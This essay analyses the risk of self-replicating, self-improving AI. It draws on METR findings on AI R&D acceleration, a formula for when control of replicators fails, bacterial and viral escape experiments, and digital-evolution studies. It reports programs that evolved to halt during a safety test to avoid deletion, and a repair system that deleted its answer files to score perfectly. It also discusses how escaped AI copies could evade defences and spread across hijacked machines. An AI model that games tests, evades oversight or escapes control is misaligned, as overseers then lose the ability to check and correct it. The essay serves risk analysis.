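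In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents did nearly all the research. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance on its own and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of that gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

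People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a 2025 experiment by METR, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had added 19%. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the experiment still gives good reason to distrust staff surveys.

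According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR researchers later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models had been improving on a benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty.

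Staff using the latest internal model thought they were working up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered their estimates very weak evidence. Even if they were right, a twelvefold speed-up of 55% of a company's work, with the rest unchanged, would make the company only about twice as fast overall.

METR's involvement makes these findings more credible than Anthropic's own announcements, but outsiders can't fully check them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow.

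### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that $p$ is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Training computation at Anthropic only needed to keep growing, even if no faster than before, to contribute to progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* cites sceptics who observe that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

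Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that self-improvement would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. At that rate, a ten-point rise would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase a self-sustaining loop would need. But they think the loop is getting stronger. Their estimate also relies on gains reported by engineers, so it has the usual weaknesses of self-reported data.

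The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about two-thirds stronger. The difference matters because models could plausibly become two-thirds more useful to researchers within a few generations.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's reasons. He reads OpenAI's data as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and he expects diminishing returns, with each further gain requiring much more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating, but the evidence now weighs against this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and METR's later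 findings included unreleased models that Naam couldn't have considered. His point about diminishing returns still holds, because progress can accelerate for a while even when each gain requires more computing power and money than the last.

Anthropic now expects more acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November the company declared that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. It based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months but, according to Infobae, had little confidence in that conclusion.

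These estimates leave self-sustaining acceleration unproven but possible within a few years. None of them supports Good's word "unquestionably".

### What changes for replicating AI

Self-improvement could turn a dying population of replicators into a growing one. Suppose R starts at 0.9 and rises by 2% each generation. A hundred copies would dwindle to about 72 over six generations, after which R would pass 1 and the population would start to recover. Defenders who measured R only at the beginning would expect the replicators to disappear.

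Self-improvement could also raise the limit on how many copies can run. If an improved version of the model that needed fifteen TV boxes per copy could do the same work on one, the same boxes could run fifteen times as many copies. Better hacking skills would give the model access to more machines, and faster improvement would leave defenders less time to respond.

An escaped AI might struggle to make such improvements itself, because even a large network of TV boxes has far too little computing power to train a leading model. Editing the software around the model takes less computation, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used a much stronger model than would fit on a TV box, and its runs were expensive. The replicators could improve more if a company published the weights of a better model and they, or the criminals who released them, downloaded it.

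Self-improvement doesn't by itself make an AI replicate. An AI can design its successor in a laboratory without obtaining a machine outside, moving its weights there or starting a copy. The successor might be much better at these steps, but it would still need an opportunity to take them and either instructions or some reason of its own to do so.

A single AI with control over important systems could do enormous harm, and self-improvement might produce one that its makers didn't understand. Bodmer therefore goes too far in arguing that computers can never threaten humanity's existence without replicating, unless they accidentally start a nuclear war. Anthropic warns that small flaws in today's models could compound as each model builds the next, until people lose control. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that as each generation arrives faster, people have less time to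 check a model before it helps build its successor. Limiting the number of copies wouldn't solve this problem, because the flaw would pass from one model to the next even if only one ran at a time.

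## What bacteria, viruses and engineered organisms show

Both sides of the dispute about replicating AI cite examples from biology. Biologists have studied these examples closely, and the results don't consistently favour either side.

### Competition in tubes and flasks

In the early 1930s Georgy Gause, a biologist in Moscow, grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature, in small tubes and fed them fresh bacteria every day. Each species multiplied and then levelled off when grown alone. When Gause put them in the same tube, both multiplied at first, but then *P. caudatum* dwindled and *P. aurelia* took over within a few weeks. He later paired *P. caudatum* with a third species, *P. bursaria*, and both survived, because one fed mostly on bacteria floating in the liquid and the other on yeast at the bottom. The competition equations predict both outcomes, the first for rivals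 with the same needs and the second for rivals with different needs.

Gause's experiments were too short for much evolution. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day someone moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, growing a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. By 2016 the experiment had run for more than 65,000 generations, according to *Bacteria Evolution on a MEGA Petri Plate*.

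Mutants that grow better have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, but none of the twelve populations has died out. Lenski's group keeps frozen samples, so it can revive the ancestors and make them compete with their descendants. After 50,000 generations, the descendants grew about 70% faster in these competitions. The gains had slowed by then but showed no sign of stopping.

One population also raised its own carrying capacity. The liquid in the flasks contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask evolved the ability to eat it, and the population grew to several times its previous size. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability after 60,000 generations. When Lenski's group restarted the experiment from frozen samples, only bacteria from the later generations evolved it again, so earlier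 mutations had apparently made this more likely. Measuring the carrying capacity at any time in the first 30,000 generations would have given the same result, and would not have predicted the later increase.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that competing AI variants would eliminate one another and leave nothing behind. But they don't show that competition makes replicators more aggressive. Lenski's bacteria became better at growing on glucose, and all twelve populations lost the ability to grow on ribose, a sugar that wasn't in their flasks. Selection favoured traits that produced more copies in that environment, and attacking other bacteria wasn't one of them.

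### How often imperfect control fails

Removing organisms puts a different kind of pressure on them than competition does. Boudry quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency". How likely this is depends on three numbers.

Suppose that defenders are removing a population that would shrink to nothing if every copy stayed vulnerable. Let $B$ be the number of copies that the population makes before it is gone, $u$ the chance that a new copy can evade the control, and $p$ the chance that such a copy founds a lasting lineage and doesn't die out through bad luck. Each new copy then defeats the control with probability $up$. The chance that none of them does is $(1-up)^B$, which is close to $e^{-Bup}$ when $up$ is small. So the chance that control fails is about

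$$1 - e^{-Bup}.$$

The extinction formula for a single founder gives $p = 1 - 1/R$, where $R$ is the reproduction number of the copies that evade control. So a $p$ of 0.3 means an $R$ of about 1.4.

If $u$ is 0.0001 and $p$ is 0.3, a population that makes 1,000 copies before defenders clear it has a 3% chance of escaping. The chance rises to 26% with 10,000 copies and 95% with 100,000. Even a control that works on almost every copy can therefore be almost certain to fail if defenders apply it too late.

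Control can also fail because it works too slowly. Suppose 10,000 copies are running when defenders act. If the defenders cut R to 0.9, the vulnerable copies make about 90,000 more before the last of them disappears, and control fails 93% of the time. If they cut R to 0.5, the vulnerable copies make only 10,000 more, and control fails 26% of the time. Either measure would be enough against a population that couldn't evolve.

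Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed this kind of failure. They built a 120 by 60 centimetre dish, the MEGA-plate, and filled it with strips of jelly containing more and more antibiotic towards the middle. *E. coli* started at the drug-free ends. In the trimethoprim version, the successive strips with the drug had 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing.

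The bacteria spread across the drug-free jelly and stopped at the first border. Then a mutant that could tolerate the drug appeared, and its descendants spread into the next strip until they reached a dose that stopped them too. They reached the highest dose of trimethoprim in 10 days. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days to reach 20,000 times the normally effective dose. Samples from the middle of the dish were 10,000 times as resistant as the original bacteria in the trimethoprim experiment and 100,000 times as resistant in the ciprofloxacin one. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment with ampicillin, which took 9 days and produced a more than 400-fold increase in resistance.

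However, the bacteria didn't reach the highest dose when Baym and colleagues removed the intermediate strips. Some partly resistant mutants appeared at the border between no drug and the highest dose, but they got no further. When the researchers put back one strip with a moderate dose, bacteria could reach the highest dose again, though too strong a dose in that strip slowed or prevented this.

The formula helps explain the difference. Suppose that evading a control takes two changes, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in a copy. If a copy needs both at once, $u$ is 1 in 100 million, and a population that makes 100,000 copies has a 0.03% chance of escaping. But if one change is enough to evade a weaker control, copies with that change can multiply under it until they too have made 100,000 copies. The chance of evading each control is then 95%, and the chance of evading both is 90%.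 Defenders who tighten their measures a little at a time may therefore help the replicators evolve ways to evade them.

On the MEGA-plate, faster mutation didn't help bacteria much. At least six times, bacteria evolved a defect in the gene for proofreading their DNA and began to collect mutations much faster than the others, but they reached the highest antibiotic dose at about the same time. The most resistant bacteria also weren't always in the lead. Some were trapped behind the advancing front by neighbours that had already eaten the food and blocked the way. When the researchers moved some of these mutants ahead of the front, they grew at doses that the leading bacteria couldn't survive. A program on the internet can contact distant machines directly, so its neighbours would be much less of an obstacle.

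Baym and colleagues don't claim that the plate simulates nature or a hospital. The antibiotic stayed in place, and nobody switched to another drug when the first one failed. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed, graduated defence can fail quickly, but it didn't test defenders who change their methods.

There is also some disagreement about how aggressively defenders should act. According to *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, decades of experience have convinced people in agriculture that pesticides stay effective longer if farmers use them to contain pests rather than eradicate them. Vulnerable pests that survive can compete with the resistant ones and hold them back. The paper's analysis finds that containment would help some patients, but that aggressive treatment works for longer in other situations, because containment also leaves more vulnerable organisms that could mutate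 and become resistant. With an AI replicator, the vulnerable copies would occupy machines that a harder-to-remove variant might otherwise take, but each copy would be another chance for such a variant to arise.

### Containment that bacteria did not escape

Genetic engineers have tried to build bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory. Many early designs used a kill switch, a gene for a poison that the cell makes when it leaves the permitted conditions. Selection favours mutants with a broken switch. Tom Ellis, a synthetic biologist at Imperial College London, says in The Scientist's *GMO Kill Switches* that these switches were very susceptible to mutation.

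A better method is to make the bacteria need something that doesn't exist in nature. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015) used a synthetic version of an amino acid, the kind of molecule that proteins are built from. They started with *E. coli* whose genetic code had a spare "word" and made that word stand for the synthetic amino acid. They then redesigned proteins that the bacterium can't live without so that they would fold properly only if they contained it. The bacteria can't make working versions of these proteins unless the synthetic amino acid is in their food.

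The first strains still produced escapees. Mandell and colleagues sequenced seven from the strains with one particular redesigned protein, and all seven had a mutation that disrupted Lon, an enzyme that breaks down misfolded proteins. With Lon disrupted, misfolded copies of that protein probably lasted long enough to function. After the researchers changed the strains to block this route, they found no escapees in 14 days, using a test that could detect about two in a trillion cells.

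Harvard Medical School's *Biological safety lock for genetically modified organisms* reports that a team under Farren Isaacs at Yale got a similar result with different methods. *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety* explains that Isaacs's team altered 22 essential proteins. Several strains that relied on one altered protein escaped at rates below about one in a million, and combining alterations reduced the rate further. The best strain relied on three altered proteins, and the team found no escapees among about 100 billion of its cells after 20 days in liquid.

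Other systems let cells escape much more often. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* measured one escapee for every 71,000 cell divisions in a strain that combined a synthetic nutrient with a poison. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* cites guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that fewer than one cell in 100 million should escape. The table uses each of these rates as $u$ and shows the chance of failure when $p$ is 0.3.

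| | u | Failure after 100,000 copies | Failure after 1 billion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One escapee per 71,000 divisions | 0.000014 | 34% | practically certain |
| NIH limit | 1 in 100 million | 0.03% | 95% |
| Mandell and colleagues' detection limit | 2.2 in a trillion | less than 0.0001% | less than 0.07% |

A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a laboratory can meet the NIH limit and still expect escapes from a small tube. A 10,000-litre industrial tank can hold about 10 million billion cells, and even at Mandell and colleagues' detection limit, in the last row, it could contain 22,000 escapees. The true rate might be far lower, but an experiment that finds no escapees only puts an upper bound on $u$.

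But $p$ was probably much lower than 0.3 for some of these bacteria. Mandell and colleagues took escapees from a strain with two redesigned proteins and mixed them with bacteria that didn't need the synthetic nutrient, starting with a hundred times as many escapees as competitors. Within eight hours the competitors outnumbered the escapees. A replicator that escapes in such poor condition may not last, and this is a better argument for the value of healthy competitors than Gause's test-tube experiments.

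Bacteria can also escape containment without mutating. Mandell and colleagues found that strains dependent on a natural nutrient could live on the remains of dead bacteria, while their engineered strains, which depended on a synthetic nutrient, couldn't. But when they mixed the engineered strains with ordinary *E. coli* that could pass on DNA, some of the engineered bacteria received working versions of the redesigned genes and escaped. This was rarer in strains with more redesigned proteins, because they had to replace more of their DNA. The researchers conclude that a low rate of escape by mutation in the laboratory is necessary for good containment but not sufficient.

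Even measured escape rates can be misleading if organisms escape by a route nobody tested. *Preventing escape and malfunction of recoded cells due to tRNA base changes*, a preprint, examines another strain of *E. coli* with an altered genetic code, which should prevent it from using genes from ordinary bacteria. But the strain could use ordinary antibiotic-resistance genes, and it escaped up to ten million times as fast as expected. At first, the cells read the foreign genes imperfectly, but just well enough to survive. By the control-failure formula, an error that large could mean that a risk calculated as negligible is actually a near certainty.

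### Why smallpox did not evolve its way out

Smallpox is the best evidence that people can remove a replicator completely even after it has spread across the world. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, the last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the organisation declared the disease eradicated in 1980. (Vets later did the same for rinderpest, a disease of cattle.)

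Smallpox was an unusually easy target for eradication. It infected only humans, so it couldn't persist in wild animals. Nearly everyone who had it developed an obvious rash, and survivors didn't go on carrying the virus. Health workers could therefore find each patient, vaccinate the people nearby, and get R below 1 without vaccinating everyone.

This control was imperfect for almost two centuries after Edward Jenner's first vaccinations in 1796, yet the virus never evolved resistance to the vaccine. So Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go too far when they say that imperfect control is *bound* to undermine itself. David Kennedy and Andrew Read, who study the evolution of disease, argued in 2017 that resistance to vaccines is much rarer than resistance to drugs for two reasons. People usually receive vaccines before they are exposed to the disease, so the virus makes few copies before the immune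 system stops it. The immune system also attacks many parts of the virus at once, while a drug often has a single target. In the formula, vaccines keep $B$ and $u$ small.

Closing a security hole before a replicator arrives is more like vaccination, and deleting copies from machines it has already taken over is more like drug treatment. By this comparison, defenders should rely on prevention as much as they can and combine several unrelated defences.

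Smallpox was easier to find than a replicating AI would be, because it caused a visible rash, while an idle copy of an AI on a forgotten device could go unnoticed. It was also harder to bring back, because only two laboratories officially hold the virus, whereas anyone could keep an AI's weights on a memory stick. Even so, smallpox killed one more person after the last natural infection, a medical photographer in Birmingham who caught it in 1978 in a building where researchers were studying the virus. A replicating AI would be eradicated only if nobody kept a copy, or if nobody who kept one ever released it.

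### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Experiments with phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, provide some of the best support for Boudry's claim that parasites and predators rarely drive their hosts or prey to extinction. Truong (2023), in *An artificial protein translation language makes bacteria resistant to viruses*, considers it nearly certain that viruses and their hosts will keep finding ways around each other's adaptations.

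Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey showed this in 2002. They grew twelve populations of bacteria together with a phage for about 400 bacterial generations, freezing samples along the way so they could test bacteria against phages from earlier and later in the experiment. The bacteria tended to resist earlier phages better than later ones. The bacteria and phages had both kept adapting, and neither had eliminated the other.

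Parasites can also keep a population from growing. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* warns that microbes with an altered genetic code might resist phages so well that they could grow unchecked in nature. This gives some support to the idea of using other software to hunt feral AI, as long as that software can keep adapting too.

The most famous case of a parasite becoming milder is the myxoma virus. The Australian authorities released it in 1950 to reduce the number of European rabbits, and at first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains killed 70% to 95%. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from the skin of living rabbits, so a strain that kills quickly has less time to spread. For example, if each rabbit with a deadly strain infects 0.3 others a day and lives for 10 days, the strain's R is 3. If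 each rabbit with a milder strain infects only 0.2 others a day but lives for 25 days, that strain's R is 5.

The rabbits also evolved resistance. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues tested young wild rabbits with a strain that killed about 90% of those from places the disease had not yet reached. After about seven years of epidemics, the same strain killed only about a quarter. The rabbits' resistance put new pressure on the virus. When Peter Kerr and colleagues infected laboratory rabbits without inherited resistance with virus samples from the 1990s, many of the samples were extremely deadly. Some caused an immune collapse resembling septic shock, a form of the disease that nobody had described in the 1950s. So parasites do not steadily become milder, and a strain that seems mild in a resistant host may kill a host without resistance.

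As Boudry would expect, the virus never exterminated Australia's rabbits. But in the early years, even the "mild" strains killed most of the rabbits they infected. Rarely driving a host to extinction is therefore a very low standard of safety, since a disease that killed most of the people it infected would be a catastrophe.

For a self-replicating AI, the host is the machine it runs on. A replicator on a hijacked TV box would lose its place if it crashed the box or made the owner suspicious, so selection might well favour AI that left its machines in working order. The same pressure would not discourage harm to other people. A variant that emptied strangers' bank accounts or attacked a hospital's computers would lose no hosts unless somebody traced the damage back to the box.

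Some parasites do exterminate their hosts. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which had probably died out. Other researchers have questioned the evidence behind these totals, but there is little doubt that it has caused some extinctions. Because the fungus infects hundreds of species, it can kill every frog of a vulnerable species in a valley and still survive on a tolerant species in the same stream.

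Predators on islands have done even more damage. Tim Doherty and colleagues found in 2016 that rats, cats and other invasive mammals had contributed to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles, or 58% of all modern extinctions in those groups. The brown tree snake, which reached Guam around the end of the Second World War, wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. It survived as the birds became rare because it also eats lizards, which remained plentiful.

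Gause put *Didinium*, a predatory microbe, in tubes with its prey, *Paramecium*. The *Didinium* ate all the *Paramecium* and then starved. When he gave the *Paramecium* some sediment to hide in, the *Didinium* died out and the surviving *Paramecium* multiplied again. Long coexistence between predators and prey is therefore not automatic. It often depends on hiding places, new arrivals from elsewhere, or a large and varied environment.

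Boudry's "rarely" is probably correct for the parasites and predators alive today, but partly because a parasite that exterminates its only host disappears too. The pairs that biologists can study are mostly those that have lasted, often after adapting to each other for a very long time. A feral AI that could run on many kinds of computer would be a newcomer with many hosts, so the chytrid fungus is a closer match than a specialist parasite that has lived with its host for a million years.

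Boudry acknowledges one exception in a footnote. Human hunters drove several species of large mammals to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He discounts this because it set a uniquely intelligent species against large, dumb animals, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with benign ones. But people who fear superintelligent AI are worried about that same kind of mismatch, so he would first need to show that the benign AIs would be strong enough to compete with the feral ones.

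A better reason to think humans would survive most parasites is that we live on every continent and number more than eight billion. The species that chytrid and invasive predators have wiped out mostly had small ranges or had evolved on islands without such enemies. The Black Death may have killed half of Europe's population in the 14th century, but it did not bring humans near extinction. Our range and numbers make extinction less likely, but they give little reassurance that a parasite won't cause a catastrophe.

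### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Bacteria copy themselves much faster than AI replicators probably would at first. One of Lenski's flasks produces about 500 million new cells a day. Anthropic thought a large botnet could carry 133,000 copies of a model. If each copy were replaced daily, that population would need about ten years to produce 500 million new ones. An AI population that depended on random copying errors would therefore evolve very slowly by bacterial standards. But the comparison doesn't put a firm limit on the speed of AI evolution, because an agent can change its notes many times without making a copy, and a population that spread to data-centre processors could be larger and faster.

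AI can also change itself deliberately. The bacteria on the MEGA-plate couldn't cross directly from no drug to the highest dose because a mutant with only some of the mutations it needed couldn't survive there. An AI agent might work out that it needed three changes, make all of them, and test the result on a machine it already controlled before trying it on a defended one. Jumping straight to a strong defence, which stopped the bacteria, might therefore be less reliable against AI.

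Skills can pass between unrelated AI systems more easily than genes pass between unrelated species. A gene that moves into a distant relative may not work there, and Mandell and colleagues could make useful transfers rarer by spreading redesigned genes around the chromosome. An AI agent could exploit a new security hole after reading a description of it, even one written by a person or a completely different model. One discovery could then raise $u$ for every copy at once, and the formula would give a poor estimate of the risk because it treats each copy's chance of escape as independent.

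Bacteria can live without people, but an escaped AI would need computers and electricity that people supply. This resembles the dependence on synthetic nutrients, but those nutrients work as a barrier only because they are absent outside the laboratory. Vulnerable computers are widespread, so a replicator that needs them is more like the strains that could live off dead bacteria. People can still patch the machines, stop making insecure ones or cut off their power. The AI's need for people may not restrain it, since selection has no foresight. A variant that spread faster by damaging power grids could become common before the loss of power stopped it, much as Gause's *Didinium* multiplied until it had nothing left to eat.

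## What experiments with evolving programs show

For more than 30 years, researchers have let computer programs copy themselves and evolve. This work, called digital evolution, avoids one weakness of the comparison with bacteria, because the replicators are software. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry rely on it for their claim that parasites and deception evolve even in very simple systems.

A typical experiment starts with one short program whose instructions make the computer copy it into an empty part of memory. The copy then does the same. Occasional errors change an instruction, and a copy passes its errors on to its own copies. The programs can't spread outside this memory, which has limited space, and they have to take turns on the processor. Programs that copy themselves faster or last longer therefore become more common, without anyone scoring or selecting them.

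### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Tom Ray built the best-known of these worlds, Tierra. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a memory with room for 60,000 instructions and an ancestor program 80 instructions long. The ancestor finds the markers at its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time, and starts the copy running. Ray set the error rate so that 3% to 8% of the ancestor's copies would contain a copying error. Once the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs. It generally removes the oldest first, but programs that make many errors are removed sooner.

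A single ancestor multiplied until about 375 programs filled the memory. After that, a program could spread only by displacing others, and shorter programs often had an advantage because they took less time to copy. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. The same memory could hold more than three times as many programs of that length, so evolution can raise the carrying capacity, as it did for Lenski's citrate-eating bacteria.

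Parasites typically appeared in Tierra within the first few million executed instructions, and one changed bit was enough to produce them. The change turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this error calculated its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. But programs in Tierra can run, though not overwrite, each other's instructions, and the offspring reproduced by running a neighbour's copying routine. When parasites became too common, many had no host within reach and died, and the hosts recovered.

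Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, and parasites of 51 instructions evolved that got around the resistance. Ray also found hyperparasites. When a parasite ran a hyperparasite's copying routine, the hyperparasite took over the parasite's share of processor time and used it from then on to copy itself. Hyperparasites drove the parasites to extinction. The hyperparasites' descendants included programs that could replicate only next to similar neighbours, and cheaters of 27 instructions that got between those neighbours and exploited them.

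Tierra strongly supports the claim that exploitation evolves easily, since Ray designed none of it into the ancestor. It is also evidence against the hope that variants would keep one another's numbers down, because the memory stayed about 80% full whatever the programs did to each other. Parasites also helped more kinds of program survive. When Ray switched off mutation and started a community with 20 sizes of host, eight sizes were left after 30 million instructions, compared with 15 when he added a parasite to the same starting community.

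Two communities died out shortly after their dominant programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. With one error per 1,000 instructions copied, a program of 1,000 instructions makes an exact copy only 37% of the time, so these programs had probably crossed Eigen's error threshold.

Ray ran Tierra on a virtual computer, a simulated machine with its own instruction set, partly because he worried that evolving programs could become viruses or worms that would be hard to eradicate. On a real computer, his programs are just data. He also thought the viruses and worms of the time were unlikely to evolve, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. This reasoning applies less well to AI agents that inherit notes, because changing one word in a sentence usually leaves it understandable.

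### Programs that evaded a test

Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives programs extra processor time for doing calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, tried to stop its programs from evolving faster replication so that he could study how they coped with harmful mutations. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise.

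Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. Selection can produce this behaviour in a few steps. Suppose an error makes a program halt on those numbers. They rarely come up in the main population, so the error does the program almost no harm and its descendants can survive. Later, a mutation doubles the replication rate of one descendant. The system would normally delete a mutant that replicated faster in the test, but this one halts and its measured rate is zero, so it goes back into the population and outbreeds its neighbours. Eventually most programs are fast ones that halt during the test, though none of them contains any representation of a test or a goal of passing it.

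Ofria then varied the test's inputs to match the main environment. Replication rates still rose, because programs evolved to do the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. If it passes and then replicates 1.5 times as fast as its neighbours, the extinction formula gives its line a 33% chance of lasting, or 17% if one includes the risk that the test deletes it. The system tested only new mutants, not exact copies of programs that had passed. A test that catches half of the fast mutants therefore halves the rate at which they take over but doesn't stop them.

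He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting in real time any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

This is close to the evidence that Boudry asked for when he doubted that AI would evolve deception. The evasive behaviour was heritable, it helped the programs reproduce, and evasive programs outcompeted the others over many generations. The result also supports the worry that testers might select for models that merely look safe. But Ofria tested his programs every time they mutated. A company that tests a few dozen candidate models a year gives evasive behaviour far fewer chances to be selected, unless it also trains the models against the test.

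Evolving programs for a purpose can also go wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe a system that evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring routine then gave it and the other candidates perfect scores. Their paper, a collection of such stories, shows that these failures happen but not how often, because its editors picked the most striking of 90 submissions.

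How programs evolve also depends on what they must do to survive. Schmidgall and Hays (2021), in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, put small neural networks into video games, where a network that lived longer had more chances to replicate. In Pong, networks evolved to hold the paddle in one spot where the rally never ended. In Space Invaders, they left the last alien alive, because killing it would have ended the game. Schmidgall and Hays found less of this behavior when networks had to keep gaining energy by doing a task. This modestly supports the domestication argument, since people can sometimes make survival depend on useful work. Even then, a simulated arm that gained energy by reaching targets evolved to spin rapidly through every possible position, until the researchers made movement use energy.

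### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor, its first self-replicating program, himself. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators could arise without a hand-written ancestor. They filled a memory with about 131,000 strings of 64 random characters. In each round, the computer joined the strings into random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves again. The programs were given no goal or score. In 40% of runs, self-replicating programs took over the memory within 16,000 rounds.

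Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly through programs modifying themselves and each other. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. Only three runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 rounds, so lucky starting strings weren't the main cause.

A follow-up by a partly overlapping team weakens this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) used a detector that finds a replicator before it spreads. The original procedure went through about 5 million programs before the first replicator appeared. Generating strings at random, with a better mix of instructions and other characters, produced one after about 94,000. But replicators can't take over unless programs interact, so interactions matter more for their spread than for their origin.

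Replicators often failed to spread. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one working replicator into a randomly filled memory, it led to a takeover within 128 rounds only 22% of the time. A neighbour's code or a mutation can destroy a lone replicator before it makes enough copies to spread.

Replicators never arose in SUBLEQ, another programming language in the experiment. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it was 60 characters long, and even a variant of the language that allowed a 25-character replicator produced none in billions of executions. Both replicators spread readily when the researchers supplied the first copy. A working AI model takes up billions of characters, so nobody needs to worry about one assembling itself from random code. The important possibility is that a person, or an AI that can already program, supplies the first copy.

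### Populations of language models

In many evolving populations of language-model agents, an outside program does the copying, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. The experiment's software removed some agents and replaced them with new ones, whose prompts were altered versions of the most profitable survivors' prompts. The agents varied and faced selection, but they didn't replicate themselves.

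Arend Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* describes the clearest experiment in which language models replicate. Each of his tiny models produces a text that is both the instructions for training a new model and the material the new model learns to reproduce. Mistakes in reproducing the text are the mutations. Hintze began with a deliberately poor replicator that copied its text exactly only 5.5% of the time. He gave all 100 models in a generation the same computation budget and drew the next generation at random from their offspring.

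In the first three generations after the ancestor, no more than 12 of the 100 models worked. By generation 16, 88 worked, and they made exact copies 92% of the time. All 88 had inherited the same two mutations, one that enlarged the network and one that made it learn faster. (The population that bred itself extinct belonged to an earlier experiment, in which Hintze favoured cheap replicators as parents whether or not their offspring worked.)

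Hintze also selected one line of models for skill at a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Its score rose from about chance to perfect in 107 steps. Models in another line carried 100 facts that didn't affect selection, and after 300 steps 26 of those facts were garbled. An escaped customer-service agent might likewise lose the gentleness its developers selected for, if it copied itself imperfectly and gentleness no longer helped it spread.

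The results were different when models passed on their weights directly, with small random changes. Average scores on the game started at 50% and never rose above 60%. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out as damage accumulated. Twelve others survived because they stopped evolving. In each, a mutation had disabled the instruction that altered the weights, and this mutation spread because none of the resulting offspring were broken.

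Hintze concludes that evolution in self-replicating language models may limit itself, since selection favours accurate copying and these models, unlike organisms, can copy themselves perfectly. His experiments support the view that replicating AI need not keep evolving, although exact copies can still multiply. But the mutations he used were blind, and he didn't test models that copy their weights exactly and then deliberately learn something new.

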